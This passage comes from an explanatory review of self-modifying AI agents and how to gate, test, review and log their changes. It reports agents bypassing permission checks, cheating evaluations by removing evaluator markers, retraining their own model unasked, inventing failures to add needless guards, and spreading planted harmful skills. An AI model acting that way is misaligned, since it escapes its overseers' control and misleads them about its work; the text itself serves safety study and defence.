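Neither Zhou and colleagues' list nor the makers' documentation described above gives a figure for the third. Default settings provide only limited evidence. GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) announced in March that the feature would be on unless these subscribers turned it off, which probably increased its use greatly. The feature is still in public preview, and the announcement doesn't include how many subscribers kept it on or how often a memory affected Copilot's work.

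Counting the agents that modify themselves would require more than counting active features, because a memory changes an agent only if the agent saves it and later uses it. Many memories may never be used. Zhou and colleagues cite a study of EvoMap, a network through which agents share stored assets, which found that 98% of its more than 1.5 million assets were never reused. A private memory folder may differ from that network, since everything in it concerns the same project, but the finding is still a clear reason not to treat the number of saved items as the number of changes in behaviour.

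A useful survey would measure what share of agents had the feature on, how many had saved something in the past month, and how many had used a saved item in a later task. The companies that run the products are best placed to collect this data, though Anthropic might need to gather extra data for Claude Code because its notes stay on each user's machine.

### Why few products change anything deeper

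Notes are common, harness changes are rare, and parameter changes are absent from the list. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the practical difficulties of deploying each kind of change.

Deeper modifications tend to have wider effects. A change to a model's parameters can even affect more than one customer. If several customers share a model, a shortcut it learns in one company's repository could appear in its work for another.

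Deeper changes are also harder to test. Copilot can check a fact by reading a few lines of code, but checking that a harness edit hasn't broken something else requires running a range of tasks. A change to the parameters may affect behaviour unrelated to the task that prompted it, and the model may get worse at things it used to do well. One user's work also provides little evidence for deciding what to train, because a successful patch doesn't show which parameter change would be worth keeping.

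Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the average cost of each use of an update:

C̄_N = C_evolve / N + C_use

Here C_evolve is the cost of producing and selecting the update, N is the number of times the agent uses it, and C_use is the cost of running the agent once. Suppose training and testing a parameter update costs $2,000. This adds $20 to each use if one small team uses the update 100 times, but only a fifth of a cent if a million people use it once each. A note that costs a few cents to write can pay for itself after a handful of tasks. This is a strong economic reason to store one user's lessons in files and to train models on lessons that apply to everyone.

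Privacy also favours storing lessons as files over training them into a shared model. A company can keep files inside the boundaries that already protect the user's code. GitHub restricts repository facts to their own repository, and Claude Code does not share its note files with other machines. If sensitive code influences the parameters of a shared model, there is no equivalent boundary between customers. Storing lessons as files still leaves some privacy concerns. Gemini CLI keeps its drafts in a local folder, but it may send excerpts of old transcripts to a Gemini model to produce them. Google instructs the background agent to remove passwords and other secrets, which is weaker than a technical guarantee.

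Finally, deeper changes are harder to reverse. Deleting one memory leaves everything else in place, but restoring earlier parameters also discards every other improvement made since.

These are good reasons for caution, but Zhou and colleagues infer them from the products and did not test them against other explanations. Companies may also find parameter updates too difficult to sell, or may be working on them privately. Although parameter updates are absent from the list, users' work can still influence a model, because an AI company can train its next model on data from many users if its terms allow it. Zhou and colleagues exclude such training because it happens outside the product, on the company's release schedule, and nobody could normally trace the result to one repository.

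The harness may be the next part of these products to change. It can affect many decisions, yet developers can test and restore it like other software. Harness improvements can also carry over to a new model, which makes them valuable to a company that doesn't train its own. Prime Intellect expects larger gains from training models specifically for a harness like Prime Agent's, which it says nobody has done yet. That would change the model's parameters too, but through a developer's training run rather than the agent's edits during a user's work.

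## How persistent changes go wrong

A single error such as the permission workaround becomes lasting through variation, selection and inheritance, three ideas that Gong and colleagues take from evolution.

In the failing-test example, variation, selection and inheritance can all happen without an attacker. Variation happens when the agent tries several commands and drafts a skill from the one that worked. Selection happens when the draft enters the skill library because the test passed. Inheritance happens when later tasks load the skill, when the agent builds other skills on it, and perhaps when a successor model trains on the transcripts.

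Selecting by task results can also throw away good lessons. Zhou and colleagues point out that a failed attempt may contain a useful diagnosis.

### What selection adds to the risk

Unsafe updates can build up because the agent proposes a lot of them or because the gate prefers them. Gong and colleagues measure the gate's contribution with what they call the selection-induced risk shift:

Δ_sel = Σₖ pₖrₖ − Σₖ qₖrₖ

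Here k indexes the candidate updates in one pool, and rₖ is the measured risk of applying candidate k to the same starting agent, such as the share of test tasks in which the updated agent does something harmful. The weight qₖ is candidate k's share of the proposals, and pₖ is its share after selection.

In one example, a gate chooses between two equally weighted candidates with harmful-action rates of 0.10 and 0.30, so the average risk of the proposals is 0.20. If the gate always chooses the second candidate, the risk after selection is 0.30, a shift of +0.10, or ten percentage points. Always choosing the first would give a shift of −0.10, and choosing at random would give an average shift of zero.

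Developers can calculate the shift only if they keep the rejected candidates and test them under the same conditions as the accepted ones. The result applies only to one kind of harm and one pool of candidates. It doesn't show why the agent proposed risky updates, or that accepting one caused a later failure. A shift of zero doesn't guarantee safety either, because the candidates may all be equally dangerous.

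### Six forms of failure

Gong and colleagues distinguish six forms that these failures can take. The examples in the table apply them to the saved workaround.

| Form | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent drift | Successive updates shift the agent's priorities away from its intended goals or constraints | The agent increasingly puts passing tests ahead of staying within its permissions |
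| Error accumulation and amplification | Later updates build on an earlier mistake | New skills use the workaround as a step, and their success makes it look sound |
| Experience contamination | Inaccurate, biased or hostile information enters what the agent keeps | The skill records the command but omits that it was safe only on a test machine |
| Safety-property erosion | A constraint that used to hold becomes weaker, even if performance improves | The agent used to stop and ask when it lacked permission, and now rarely does |
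| Evaluator drift and selection distortion | The standards for judging updates change, or a fixed evaluator keeps favouring bad ones | Developers tune a judge model on accepted patches, and it starts to approve bypasses |
| Risk inheritance and propagation | An unsafe tendency reaches derived skills, successor models or other agents | A new model learns the shortcut from the old agent's transcripts |

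One update can take several of these forms at once, and the forms don't follow a fixed order. They also don't cover every kind of deterioration. For example, an agent that forgets how to write a certain kind of program has lost an ability but has not necessarily become less safe.

The list is more useful as a guide to what to look for than as a record of what has happened. Many of the studies behind it examined a single round of training or a single attack, and Gong and colleagues acknowledge that such studies don't necessarily show that risk builds up over repeated self-improvement. Experiments that let an agent keep its changes and then test it again provide more direct evidence.

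### Refusals that weaken with experience

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call self-modification "misevolution" when it leads to unintended and possibly harmful results. They tested changes to memory, workflow, tools and model parameters.

In the memory experiment, a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, an open model from Alibaba, worked through SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and saved strategies from its attempts. The researchers then gave it requests for harmful code. It refused 99.4% of them without the saved strategies and 54.4% with the strategies in its prompt. The share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

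This is a severe weakening of a safety property, and the strategies came from ordinary bug fixing. But the comparison was between an agent with saved strategies and one with none, so some of the drop may come from giving the model any large block of coding advice, whatever the agent had learned.

A change of workflow had a similar effect. An automatic search ran for 20 rounds to find the workflow that did best on a set of programming exercises. The winner generated three answers independently and then combined them. The refusal rate for harmful requests, already low at 36.3%, fell to 5.6%. Shao and colleagues found that the combining step tended to select more detailed answers, which can be more dangerous when the request is harmful. Nothing in this workflow looks unsafe, so a reviewer could easily have approved it.

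The tool experiment most closely resembles the saved workaround. In each of 25 cases, an agent first did a harmless job for which it might build a tool, such as unpacking an archive. It then got a similar job in which security mattered, such as unpacking an archive that might contain a malicious file path. Across eight models, the agents handled the second job unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. Sometimes the tool was vulnerable. In other cases the tool was sound, but the agent left out a check when using it.

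Shao and colleagues also found that when models trained on data they had generated themselves, their safety scores fell gradually over 200 training steps. In contrast, a simulated customer-service agent that learned through memory remained stable until round 60 of 100, when its safety suddenly collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it went on to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. The researchers used only 10 test queries at each point, so the result illustrates sudden failure but doesn't measure how common it is.

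The attempted remedies helped only partly. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Extra safety training raised one self-trained model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, also below its original level.

### Wrong answers stored as right ones

An agent that learns from past work has to know which attempts succeeded. Outside a benchmark there is often no answer key, so the agent may grade itself. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models approve their own wrong answers to factual questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 marked 41%, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini marked 54%. The researchers did not check correctness the same way for every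 model, so these figures can't be used to rank the models.

They then tested how such grades affect later work. The agent had to turn 1,534 plain-language questions into database queries. For each question, it retrieved the four most similar past attempts and their grades, wrote a query, graded the result and stored it. The agent answered 52.4% of the questions correctly without any memory, 54.0% with self-graded memory and 56.9% with corrected grades.

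The correction lowered the stored grade of a query that failed to run reliably, returned nothing when the question called for an answer, or searched for a name that didn't appear in the question. It did not use the right answers, but about 90% of the attempts it flagged were wrong. The gain over self-graded memory was 1.9 percentage points in one run and 3.9 in the other. Both differences were statistically significant, but two runs are too few to establish the size of the effect. Self-graded memory also did better than no memory, so the false grades reduced the benefit of memory but did not eliminate it.

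The experiment also gives a rare measurement of errors feeding on themselves. Asadolahi and colleagues model the agent's error rate as

e(p) = e₀ + κp

where p is the share of trusted memories that are wrong, e₀ is the error rate with a clean memory, and κ is how strongly wrong memories lead to new errors. They measured e₀ as 0.32 and κ as 0.38. The agent approved 76% of its wrong queries and 90% of its right ones. If memories had no effect on later work, the wrong share of trusted memories would be

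(0.32 × 0.76) / (0.32 × 0.76 + 0.68 × 0.90) ≈ 28%

But wrong memories cause more errors, and the agent approves most of those too. With this feedback included, the model predicts that the share of wrong memories settles at 45%. The researchers observed 42%. The memory was much less reliable than the agent's leniency alone would explain, although the share of wrong memories levelled off well below 100%.

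Having a stronger model, GPT-5.4, check the grades helped only a little with the factual answers, because it tended to make mistakes about the same answers that Claude Haiku had overrated. The correlation between the two models' errors was 0.31. For a checker that looked up outside evidence, the correlation with Haiku's errors was only 0.05, and its verdicts were much more accurate. A second opinion is more useful when it rests on different evidence, even if the second model is no more capable.

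### Rules against failures that never happened

Agents can also change themselves to correct mistakes that never happened. *Phantom Guardrails* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a small board game to test models that improve a harness by reading its logs. Each model could add guards, pieces of code that repair or block certain moves. One guard blocked violations of an unspecified "special rule". In the main test, every move was legal and labelled as legal in the log, so the right response was to add no guards.

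The researchers ran five models 12 times each on every set of games. When the games had no noticeable pattern, none of the 60 runs added the special-rule guard. When some games happened to repeat a square, 15 of the 60 runs added it, and the models cited violations that had not occurred. In a control test with real illegal moves, all 60 runs added the guard, so the models could recognise when it was needed.

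Three things had to coincide for a model to invent a failure:

- The pattern resembled a rule from familiar board games. Three other patterns, such as moves along a diagonal, produced no invented failures in 180 runs.
- The instructions left open whether there were further rules. One sentence stating that the list of rules was complete reduced the count from 15 to zero.
- The instructions told the model that it was looking at failing games. Neutral wording also reduced the count to zero.

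These results are clear, but they come from one simple game, and one model, GLM-5.1, accounted for 11 of the 15 cases. Two of the five models invented no failures.

The 15 cases were single proposals that had not yet passed any gate. To see whether such guards would last, Wang and colleagues ran a four-round loop that accepted any guard that didn't lower the score and never removed one. The unneeded guard was in 1 of 60 harnesses after the first round and 11 after the fourth. This happened even when the instructions were neutral and a perfect score was shown, apparently because the loop's standing task was to add guards.

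If the chance of entry in each round is q, the chance that the guard has entered after k rounds is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

The researchers estimated q at 0.05, which would make the chance 19% after four rounds and 64% after 20. The 20-round projection is shaky because the rate was not constant, with seven of the 11 guards entering in the second round. The ban on removal was also a deliberate simplification. In a separate test, models that got a second look at the guard removed it 88% of the time.

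The unneeded guard had no effect on play, so a gate that checked only the score had no basis for rejecting it. In a real harness, such a guard would slow operation and add code to maintain. A stricter gate credited a guard only if the model could cite a real failure that the guard prevented. In this game, it kept out every unneeded guard and accepted all the useful ones.

### Harmful skills that outlive their source

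Agents that share skills can copy a problem from someone else's work into their own. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied this as a deliberate attack in *EVOMAL*. They added eight harmful skills to a library of 232 ordinary ones and had agents use the library for 153 software tasks. All harmful code ran in a sandbox with fake credentials and no outside network access.

Across six models, the agents saved a new skill containing the harmful code in 20.3% to 41.8% of tasks. Wu and colleagues then removed the eight original skills and let the agents continue. Three of the six models remained affected, and the worst, Qwen3, was still saving a new harmful skill in 68% of tasks in the fifth round.

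Deleting the source failed because the agents' own skills had become new sources. Blocking every planted name caught none of 275 harmful skills that the agents had written, because the agents had chosen new names.

Wu and colleagues compare the spread of harmful skills to an epidemic, which continues only if each case leads to more than one new case on average. The number of new cases depends on how readily an agent copies a skill and how often later tasks retrieve the copy. DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied harmful skills more readily than Gemma 4, but its copies matched fewer later tasks, and the skills died out with DeepSeek while persisting with Gemma. The researchers' formula had wrongly predicted that the skills would keep spreading with DeepSeek, so it is only a rough guide to which models are at risk.

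A short standing instruction not to reproduce the suspicious material cut the rate of spread to 6.7% or less in every test of the attack, without a statistically significant loss in completed tasks. Wu and colleagues note that default agents lack this instruction and that its effect depends on the model.

### An agent that retrained its own model

The experiments with memories, guards and skills did not change the agents' parameters. In September 2026, the AI security lab Irregular described an agent that changed its parameters without being told to. According to TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, the agent ran on one of Alibaba's open Qwen models and maintained an application that translated ordinary questions into a fictional query language. Irregular told it that users were getting wrong answers, asked it to make sure the assistant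 handled their queries, and gave it full command-line access.

The agent trained a new version of the model behind the application and put it into service, although it could have edited the application's code instead. The same model also powered the agent, so the agent had replaced part of itself in fixing the application. Irregular calls this "agentic self-modification".

The request was for ordinary maintenance, so someone reading it would have had little reason to expect a new model. The agent also can't be clearly separated from its product in this case. A rule that lets an agent change the application but not itself cannot work if both depend on the same model.

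The change also had side effects. Irregular had planted six made-up pieces of private information in the training data, and the new model could reproduce three of them: an access key, an email address and a home address. Secrets that the agent could previously have read only in a file were now stored in the model's parameters. In another test, the agent retrained the model and removed a restriction it had already learned.

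TechRadar doesn't give the number of runs, so its report shows that an agent can do this, but not how often one would. Irregular also made self-modification possible by setting up a shared model and very broad permissions. An agent without permission to train or replace the model could not have made the same change.

### What has been seen outside constructed tests

In all these experiments, researchers arranged the conditions under which a change could go wrong, by writing the game, planting the skills or choosing a model to serve two purposes. This is a good way to find out whether a mechanism exists and what stops it, but it can't provide a failure rate for the coding assistants people use at work, where the tasks, permissions and amount of supervision differ.

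Some evidence comes from less artificial settings. Wu and colleagues cite an audit of 98,380 skills in public marketplaces that found 157 deliberately malicious ones, or about 0.16%. The audit did not establish that agents had copied these into skills of their own.

AI agents have also cheated during real research work. Digital Trends' *Anthropic just showed an early version of self-improving AI* reports that Anthropic found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 automated research runs it monitored (2.4%). Some agents tried to game the tests or hide steps that broke the rules. The runs were part of an effort to improve the behaviour of other models, so successful cheating could have affected what Anthropic learned from the research. However, the runs took place inside Anthropic, and the figure counts cheating during a run, not cheating that carried over into later runs.

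Cheating carried over in two cases described earlier. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept an agent that had earned a perfect score by removing the markers its evaluator relied on, and Prime Agent saved skills for cheating at Factorio. In both cases the developers were running their own experiments and examined what the agent had done.

No comparable study has followed the saved memories and skills of a widely used product through months of ordinary work. A bad skill in such a product could be hard to notice, so having few documented cases from deployment is only weak evidence that these failures are rare.

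## Testing and approving a change before it takes effect

In the failing-test example, the gate was the act of saving a file, so the workaround became a skill as soon as the agent wrote it down. A stronger gate has five steps, and the workaround could fail at any of them:

1. Limit what may change. The owner decides in advance which parts of itself the agent can edit. The search in *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* (2026), for example, can change only the components that a harness framework opens to its users, while the framework and the model stay fixed.
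2. Isolate the candidate. The new skill goes into a copy of the agent that works on test tasks and has no access to the company's systems.
3. Test the candidate. The copy attempts tasks where the skill should help and tasks where it could do harm, including one where the right response to a permission error is to stop and ask.
4. Authorise the change. A person, or a fixed rule that a person has chosen, decides whether the results are good enough.
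5. Restrict where the change applies. An accepted skill may start in one project or on a small share of tasks. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists this kind of gradual release, or canary deployment, among the safeguards that self-changing harnesses need.

Authorisation is separate from testing because good test results don't determine how much power the new version should have. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may spend up to 100 units and produces two improved successors. Either successor could safely take over the spending limit, but if both do, they can spend 200 units together, even though each passed its own check.

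### Keeping the decision outside the agent

An agent may propose changes, but it must not control the evaluator, the approval rule or its own permissions. If it controlled the evaluator, it could raise its score without improving. If it could edit the approval rule, it could use one accepted change to loosen the conditions for the next. If it could extend its own permissions, it could skip testing and approval and write directly to the live skill folder.

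The evaluator includes the records behind a result. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) treats these records as part of the final assessment. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's side experiment, they were the log markers.

The same model may still propose the changes. In *Self-Harness* (2026), a model proposes small edits to its own harness, but tests on held-out tasks and an explicit acceptance rule determine which edits stay.

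A common way to separate proposal from approval is to have a second model judge the change, but its judgement may not be independent, because two models can make the same mistakes. Asadolahi and colleagues found this when GPT-5.4 checked Claude Haiku's grades. Gong and colleagues also cite studies in which model judges favoured answers because of their position or style.

A certifier's independence also depends on who controls it. Zhu and Wang describe a candidate that collects approvals from several certifiers with different names, all of which it controls. Their protocol accounts for who controls each certifier, so these approvals don't count as independent evidence.

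### The Self-Healing Harness

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, built a gate for agents that write rules for themselves in ordinary language. The model's parameters stay fixed. The harness works in four stages:

- Detect. After every turn, an evaluator scores the agent's progress from 0 to 1. The harness raises a flag if the score goes 10 turns without a meaningful gain and has never reached 0.5, or if it falls more than 0.15 below its best value. A low score alone is not enough, because a long task can start slowly. The harness then checks details such as whether the agent used its tools correctly, and saves the session as a test case only if these checks confirm a failure.
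- Notice. The harness posts the finding in a workspace outside the conversation, where the agent can look it up.
- Heal. The agent inspects the record of the failure and writes a rule meant to prevent it.
- Validate. The harness tests the rule, then promotes or retires it.

The preferred test is a replay of old sessions with the new rule in place. Each round uses up to three sessions with the same kind of failure and up to two protected cases, which are sessions that scored well on at least one measure. Let Δⱼ(i) be the change in the score on measure j when the harness replays session i. The harness promotes the rule if

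Δ_target(i) ≥ 0.05 for at least one failed session, and

Δⱼ(i) > −0.05 for every replayed session and every measure.

Here "target" is the measure the rule is supposed to improve. A single drop of 0.05 or more leads to rejection, however large the improvement elsewhere.

In Tayebati and colleagues' design, the agent's tools give it no access to the evaluator, the gate, the stored test cases or the record of promotions. This separation works only if the agent respects it, and they do not claim to defend against an agent that manipulates the evaluator or stores its changes somewhere else.

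The candidate rule is less well isolated, because some trials measure its effect on live sessions, where it can already influence the agent's work. When replay is impossible, the harness monitors the next three sessions and promotes the rule if the failure stops or happens sufficiently less often. This forward trial has no protected cases, so it cannot detect damage elsewhere.

### What the gate caught

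Tayebati and colleagues ran agents with and without the harness on four sets of tasks: 168 tasks from AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps; 10 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench; and 50 airline and 114 retail customer-service tasks from τ²-bench. Four models attempted each task four times, which gave 16 matched pairs of runs. The reported results come from the benchmarks' own graders, so a lenient evaluator inside the harness could not inflate them.

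The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the gate promoted 1,244. Replay accounted for 420 promotions and 383 rejections. In 211 cases, about a quarter of all replay decisions, the rejected rule helped with the failure that prompted it but damaged something that had worked before. A gate that checked only whether a rule helped with that failure would have accepted all 211.

This is good evidence that useful-looking changes often have side effects, but the exact count is uncertain. Two protected cases can't cover everything an agent does, so the gate probably missed some harmful rules. Agents also vary from run to run, and the researchers did not repeat the replays to check that the verdicts were stable, so some of the 211 rules may have been harmless.

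Forward trials provided much less protection. The harness relied on them for Terminal-Bench, where replaying a session would have meant rebuilding its whole environment, and all 70 proposed rules passed.

The average task-completion score was higher with the harness in all 16 pairs, but the difference was statistically significant in only two. In the larger of these, which covered 166 AppWorld tasks with GPT-5.6 Terra, the score rose from 0.701 to 0.723.

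The gate may not have caused these gains, because the harness also alerts the agent to failures and uses more computation. With the harness, total costs were 1.72 times as high, and the average AppWorld trial with GPT-5.6 Terra took 109 seconds, up from 17. Tayebati and colleagues designed an experiment to compare the harness with an otherwise identical one that accepts every rule immediately, but they did not run it.

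The permission workaround would probably have passed this gate, because it makes the failing test succeed and the experiment measured task performance, not permissions. Developers could add a permission check to the same gate.

The evaluator also needed testing. During development, the model judges wrongly marked agents down for using the harness's own tools. This error appeared in 14% of their sampled explanations, then fell to 0.17% after the researchers changed the instructions.

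### Separate tasks for building, selecting and judging

Scores can overstate progress when they come from the same problems that guided the search, as with the Darwin Gödel Machine. A developer therefore needs three separate sets of problems: a building set that the agent learns from, a selection set that the gate uses to compare candidates, and a final set that is not used until the search is over.

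Research systems don't always keep these apart. The robot system in *Scale and Selection* (2026) runs the same cases in every round and gives the evidence from them to the model that designs the next harness. The paper rightly calls these cases a training sample, because a harness could score well by fitting them in particular. The held-out tasks in *Self-Harness* are better protected, but they become a selection set once they are used to decide which edits stay, so a fair final score would need new tasks. The Self-Healing Harness adapted during a single pass through each benchmark, so its results don't show whether the accumulated rules would help on other tasks.

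Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing the updated agent with a frozen copy from before the update. Both should attempt the same tasks with the same model and computing budget. An old score is a less reliable baseline because the tools or test environment may have changed since it was recorded.

The comparison gives two rates:

gain rate = tasks that only the updated agent solves / all tasks

regression rate = tasks that only the frozen copy solves / all tasks

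Suppose that, compared with the previous version, an update newly passes 9 of 100 held-out tasks and newly fails 4. The gain rate is 9%, the regression rate is 4%, and the total score rises by 5 points. A gate based only on the total score would accept the update. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) describes a loop with this kind of gate. A separate evaluator agent scores each version, and the loop keeps any version that beats the best score so far.

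But if one of the four lost tasks tests whether the agent stops when it lacks permission, the gate should reject the update even though the total score went up. Fixing nine bugs does not make it acceptable to bypass a permission check. Tasks like this should be requirements that every update must meet, separate from the total score.

The evidence of improvement in this example is also weak. If the update made no real difference, the 13 changed results would still split at least as unevenly as 9 to 4 about 27% of the time. The developer could run more tasks, or run each one several times, to find out whether the gain is real. The permission failure might be due to chance too, but it is reason enough to hold back the update until someone has investigated.

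### How small risks add up

Even a good gate makes mistakes, and a self-modifying agent goes through it many times. If each accepted update has an independent chance p of being harmful, the chance that at least one of n updates is harmful is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each accepted update has an independent 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of 100 is harmful is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Keeping that overall chance below 5% would require a chance of about one in 2,000 per update. Showing that an approval gate is this reliable would be hard. To be 95% confident that the chance per update is below even 1%, a developer would have to examine about 300 randomly chosen accepted updates and find none harmful.

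Updates to one agent will often violate the independence assumption. If the same model proposes every update and the same evaluator checks them, one blind spot can let through many bad updates of the same kind. In the extreme case, either all 100 updates share a flaw or none does. With p still at 1%, the chance of any harm is then only 1%, but if harm occurs, all 100 updates are harmful. Dependence can also make later updates riskier, for example when the agent builds new skills on the workaround. The 63% figure therefore illustrates how quickly small risks can add up and is not a forecast for any particular agent.

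The formula also leaves out harm from combinations of updates. In the AppWorld run with GPT-5.6 Luna, the harness started 0.017 ahead of the plain agent and ended 0.016 behind it. The average number of active rules rose from 13 in the first quarter of the run to 70 in the last. Each promoted rule had passed the gate. The rules may have given conflicting advice, or the growing collection may have distracted the model; Tayebati and colleagues could not tell which. Of the five runs they tracked this way, only this one showed a statistically significant decline.

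The Self-Healing Harness has a guard against this problem, which replays stored cases with all the active rules in place. The guard covers only sessions that the harness had saved as failures and looks for drops of at least 0.05 in a single case, so it could not have detected this decline, which was smaller and spread over many tasks. A better safeguard would regularly compare the agent, with all its accumulated changes, against the original version on a sample of ordinary work. A limit on the number of active rules might also help, since these runs had none.

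### Proving that an agent stays within a rule

Tests can cover only some situations. Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, use mathematical proof for the requirements that must hold in every situation, and tests for everything else. Their system looks for the agent program f with the highest average reward on a set of examples, subject to the condition

for every input x, Φ(x) ⇒ Ψ(x, f(x))

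Φ describes the valid inputs, and Ψ describes what the output must satisfy. SEVerA proves only that the agent stays within its constraints. This is a much weaker requirement than that of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which had to prove that a change was useful.

One of its tasks is to add notes to a program so that an automatic checker can prove the program correct. Agents have cheated at this by quietly changing the program to make the proof easier. SEVerA's constraint is that the output must be a valid program and must match the original except for the added notes. It enforces this as follows:

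1. A planning model writes a contract for each call to a language model, along with a simple fallback program that satisfies the contract without using a model.
2. A verifier checks the fallback and proves that the whole agent meets the user's specification if every contract holds.
3. When the agent runs, a checker tests each answer from the language model against the contract. If the answer fails, the model tries again with information about what was wrong.
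4. If every attempt fails, the agent uses the fallback. In this task, the fallback returns the original program unchanged.

SEVerA's guarantee does not depend on the model's parameters, so further training cannot break it. Developers of self-modifying systems can therefore let the parameters change without proving the guarantee again.

Banerjee and colleagues report that SEVerA violated no constraints in any of their four kinds of task. On HumanEvalDafny, a benchmark for the program-checking task, it succeeded 97.0% of the time, compared with 86.9% for the best alternative. With the small model Qwen3-8B, it succeeded on 52.6% of τ²-bench's airline tasks, which shows that an agent can follow every formal rule and still fail nearly half its tasks.

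The proof also depends on the quality of the specification. Banerjee and colleagues assume that the user describes the available tools correctly, and SEVerA does not verify this. A contract could block the permission workaround if a reliable checker can recognise every forbidden command. A requirement such as "treat the customer fairly" has no such checker, so it would still need tests and human judgement.

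### Changing a robot between missions

*RegenHarness* (Wang, Jie and colleagues, 2026) applies a gate to a four-legged robot that inspects a warehouse. The system may revise how the robot selects information, plans tasks, chooses among its skills and recovers from errors. It may not change the model's parameters or weaken the acceptance rule, the check that confirms completed work, or the robot's safety controls.

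Each candidate change comes with a record of the part it modifies, the missions that prompted it, its intended effect and the version to restore if it fails. A fixed set of tests covers normal tasks and known problems, such as outdated evidence and duplicate requests. Before release, the candidate must keep the safety rules intact, cause no regression on the chosen tests, improve a measure specified in advance, and be authorised.

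An accepted change takes effect only between missions, so a robot that has already set out keeps its old configuration until it finishes. This restriction makes sense for any agent whose work takes many steps, because a change partway through could leave it with a plan from one version and recovery rules from another. *DynaHarness* (2026) also makes its changes offline, after comparing versions in paired tests.

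The robot's trials show why tests must be designed carefully. In one mission, the robot had to walk a circuit and return. It started about 0.23 metres from its goal, and the system counted any position within 0.40 metres of the goal as an arrival. A test that checked only the final position would have passed a robot that never moved. The system also required evidence that the robot had left and come back.

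These trials show that the robot can carry out and document an inspection. They did not test updates, so they provide no evidence that the gate accepts good changes and rejects bad ones.

| System | What may change | What a change must pass | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Healing Harness | Rules in ordinary language | Replay of failures and protected cases, or a forward trial | Few protected cases, and no measure of permission violations |
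| SEVerA | The agent's program and the parameters of models it uses | A proof that the agent meets its specification | The specification may be wrong or incomplete |
| RegenHarness | The robot's planning and recovery settings | Fixed tests, a gain on a chosen measure, and authorisation | The trials tested missions, not updates |

### What human reviewers can judge

People are well placed to judge whether a change is permissible. Someone who reads the workaround skill can see that it bypasses a permission check, and may know that the company never intended to allow this. A test suite catches the bypass only if someone has written a test for it.

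Reading a change is an unreliable way to predict its side effects. Tayebati and colleagues give the example of a rule that tells an agent to verify a file's location before doing anything destructive. Most reviewers would probably approve it, but the gate would reject it if it harmed a protected case. Such conflicts were the most common reason for rejection in their replays. A workflow change can look just as harmless, like the three-answer workflow that Shao and colleagues found weakened refusals. Parameter changes are even harder to judge, since a reviewer can learn almost nothing from reading the numbers. Reviewers need test results alongside the change, especially a list of what got worse.

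The number of changes is another problem. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each of the 2,306 rules in the Self-Healing Harness experiment, reviewing them all would take 192 hours, or nearly five working weeks. One run produced 402 rules in 448 trials. The promoted rules were short, averaging 348 characters, but a reviewer would also have to understand the failure behind each one. The experiment had no human reviewers, so it didn't test how well people would cope with this workload. Most of the products described earlier avoid it by saving changes without approval.

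If a person must approve every change, a reviewer with hundreds of requests may start approving them without reading them. The approvals would then make the changes look safer than they are.

It makes sense to approve narrow, reversible changes automatically so that people can focus on the rest. For example, a note telling the system how to build one software project could take effect after passing automatic tests. Any change to permissions, the evaluator, the approval gate or the model's parameters should require a person's approval, as should any change that reaches other users. Reviewers could also check a random sample of the automatic approvals to estimate how many bad changes get through.

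Whether a change is reversible depends on what the agent does with it as well as on whether the change itself can be undone. A skill is easy to delete, but deleting it cannot unsend an email that the agent sent while using it. A small change to an agent that makes payments may need more scrutiny than a large change to one that only drafts text.

A program outside the agent should decide which kind of approval a change needs by checking which files the change touches and which commands it contains. The agent must not make this decision itself, because it could label a permission workaround as a harmless project note. The program would send that workaround to a person because it includes a command that affects permissions.

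## Recording changes and undoing them

Even a good gate will accept some harmful changes, so an agent's owner also needs a way to find and undo them. In the failing-test example, the skill file alone doesn't show where the workaround came from, who accepted it, or what the agent has built on it since.

### What a change record should contain

The table shows a useful record for the workaround, supposing that an automatic gate accepted it on the basis of one passing test.

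| Part of the record | Entry for the workaround |
|---|---|
| The change | The text of the new skill, and a note that no earlier version exists |
| Its source | The task, the session, the model version and the permission error that prompted it |
| Test evidence | One test passed after the agent ran the command; nobody tested for permission violations |
| The approver | The automatic rule, with its version number |
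| Change in permissions | None granted, but the command writes to a protected folder |
| Everything derived from it | Empty at first |

Most entries are final once the change takes effect. The last must grow whenever the agent uses the skill to make something else.

Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, describe a prototype that builds records like these from a coding agent's ordinary logs. They ask whether the evidence for a change is newer than the change, since a test that ran before the last edit doesn't cover that edit. They found that 40 of 3,548 requests to edit a file did not succeed, so a log of requests alone would list edits that never happened. They also found text that looked like a password or access key in 1,326 log entries, from 16 of the 45 sessions they studied. Soei removes such text before it saves anything.

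The record must also be hard to alter unnoticed. Soei gives each entry eᵢ a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the entry and the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Changing an old entry changes its hash and every later hash. The researchers altered one entry in the middle of a log of 42,398, and the check detected the change. The log took up 15.2 megabytes and checking all of it took about a third of a second, so storage and checking time are not good reasons to go without such a log. But an agent that could rewrite the whole log could also recompute all the hashes, so the owner should keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere the agent can't write to.

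### How often the evidence is missing

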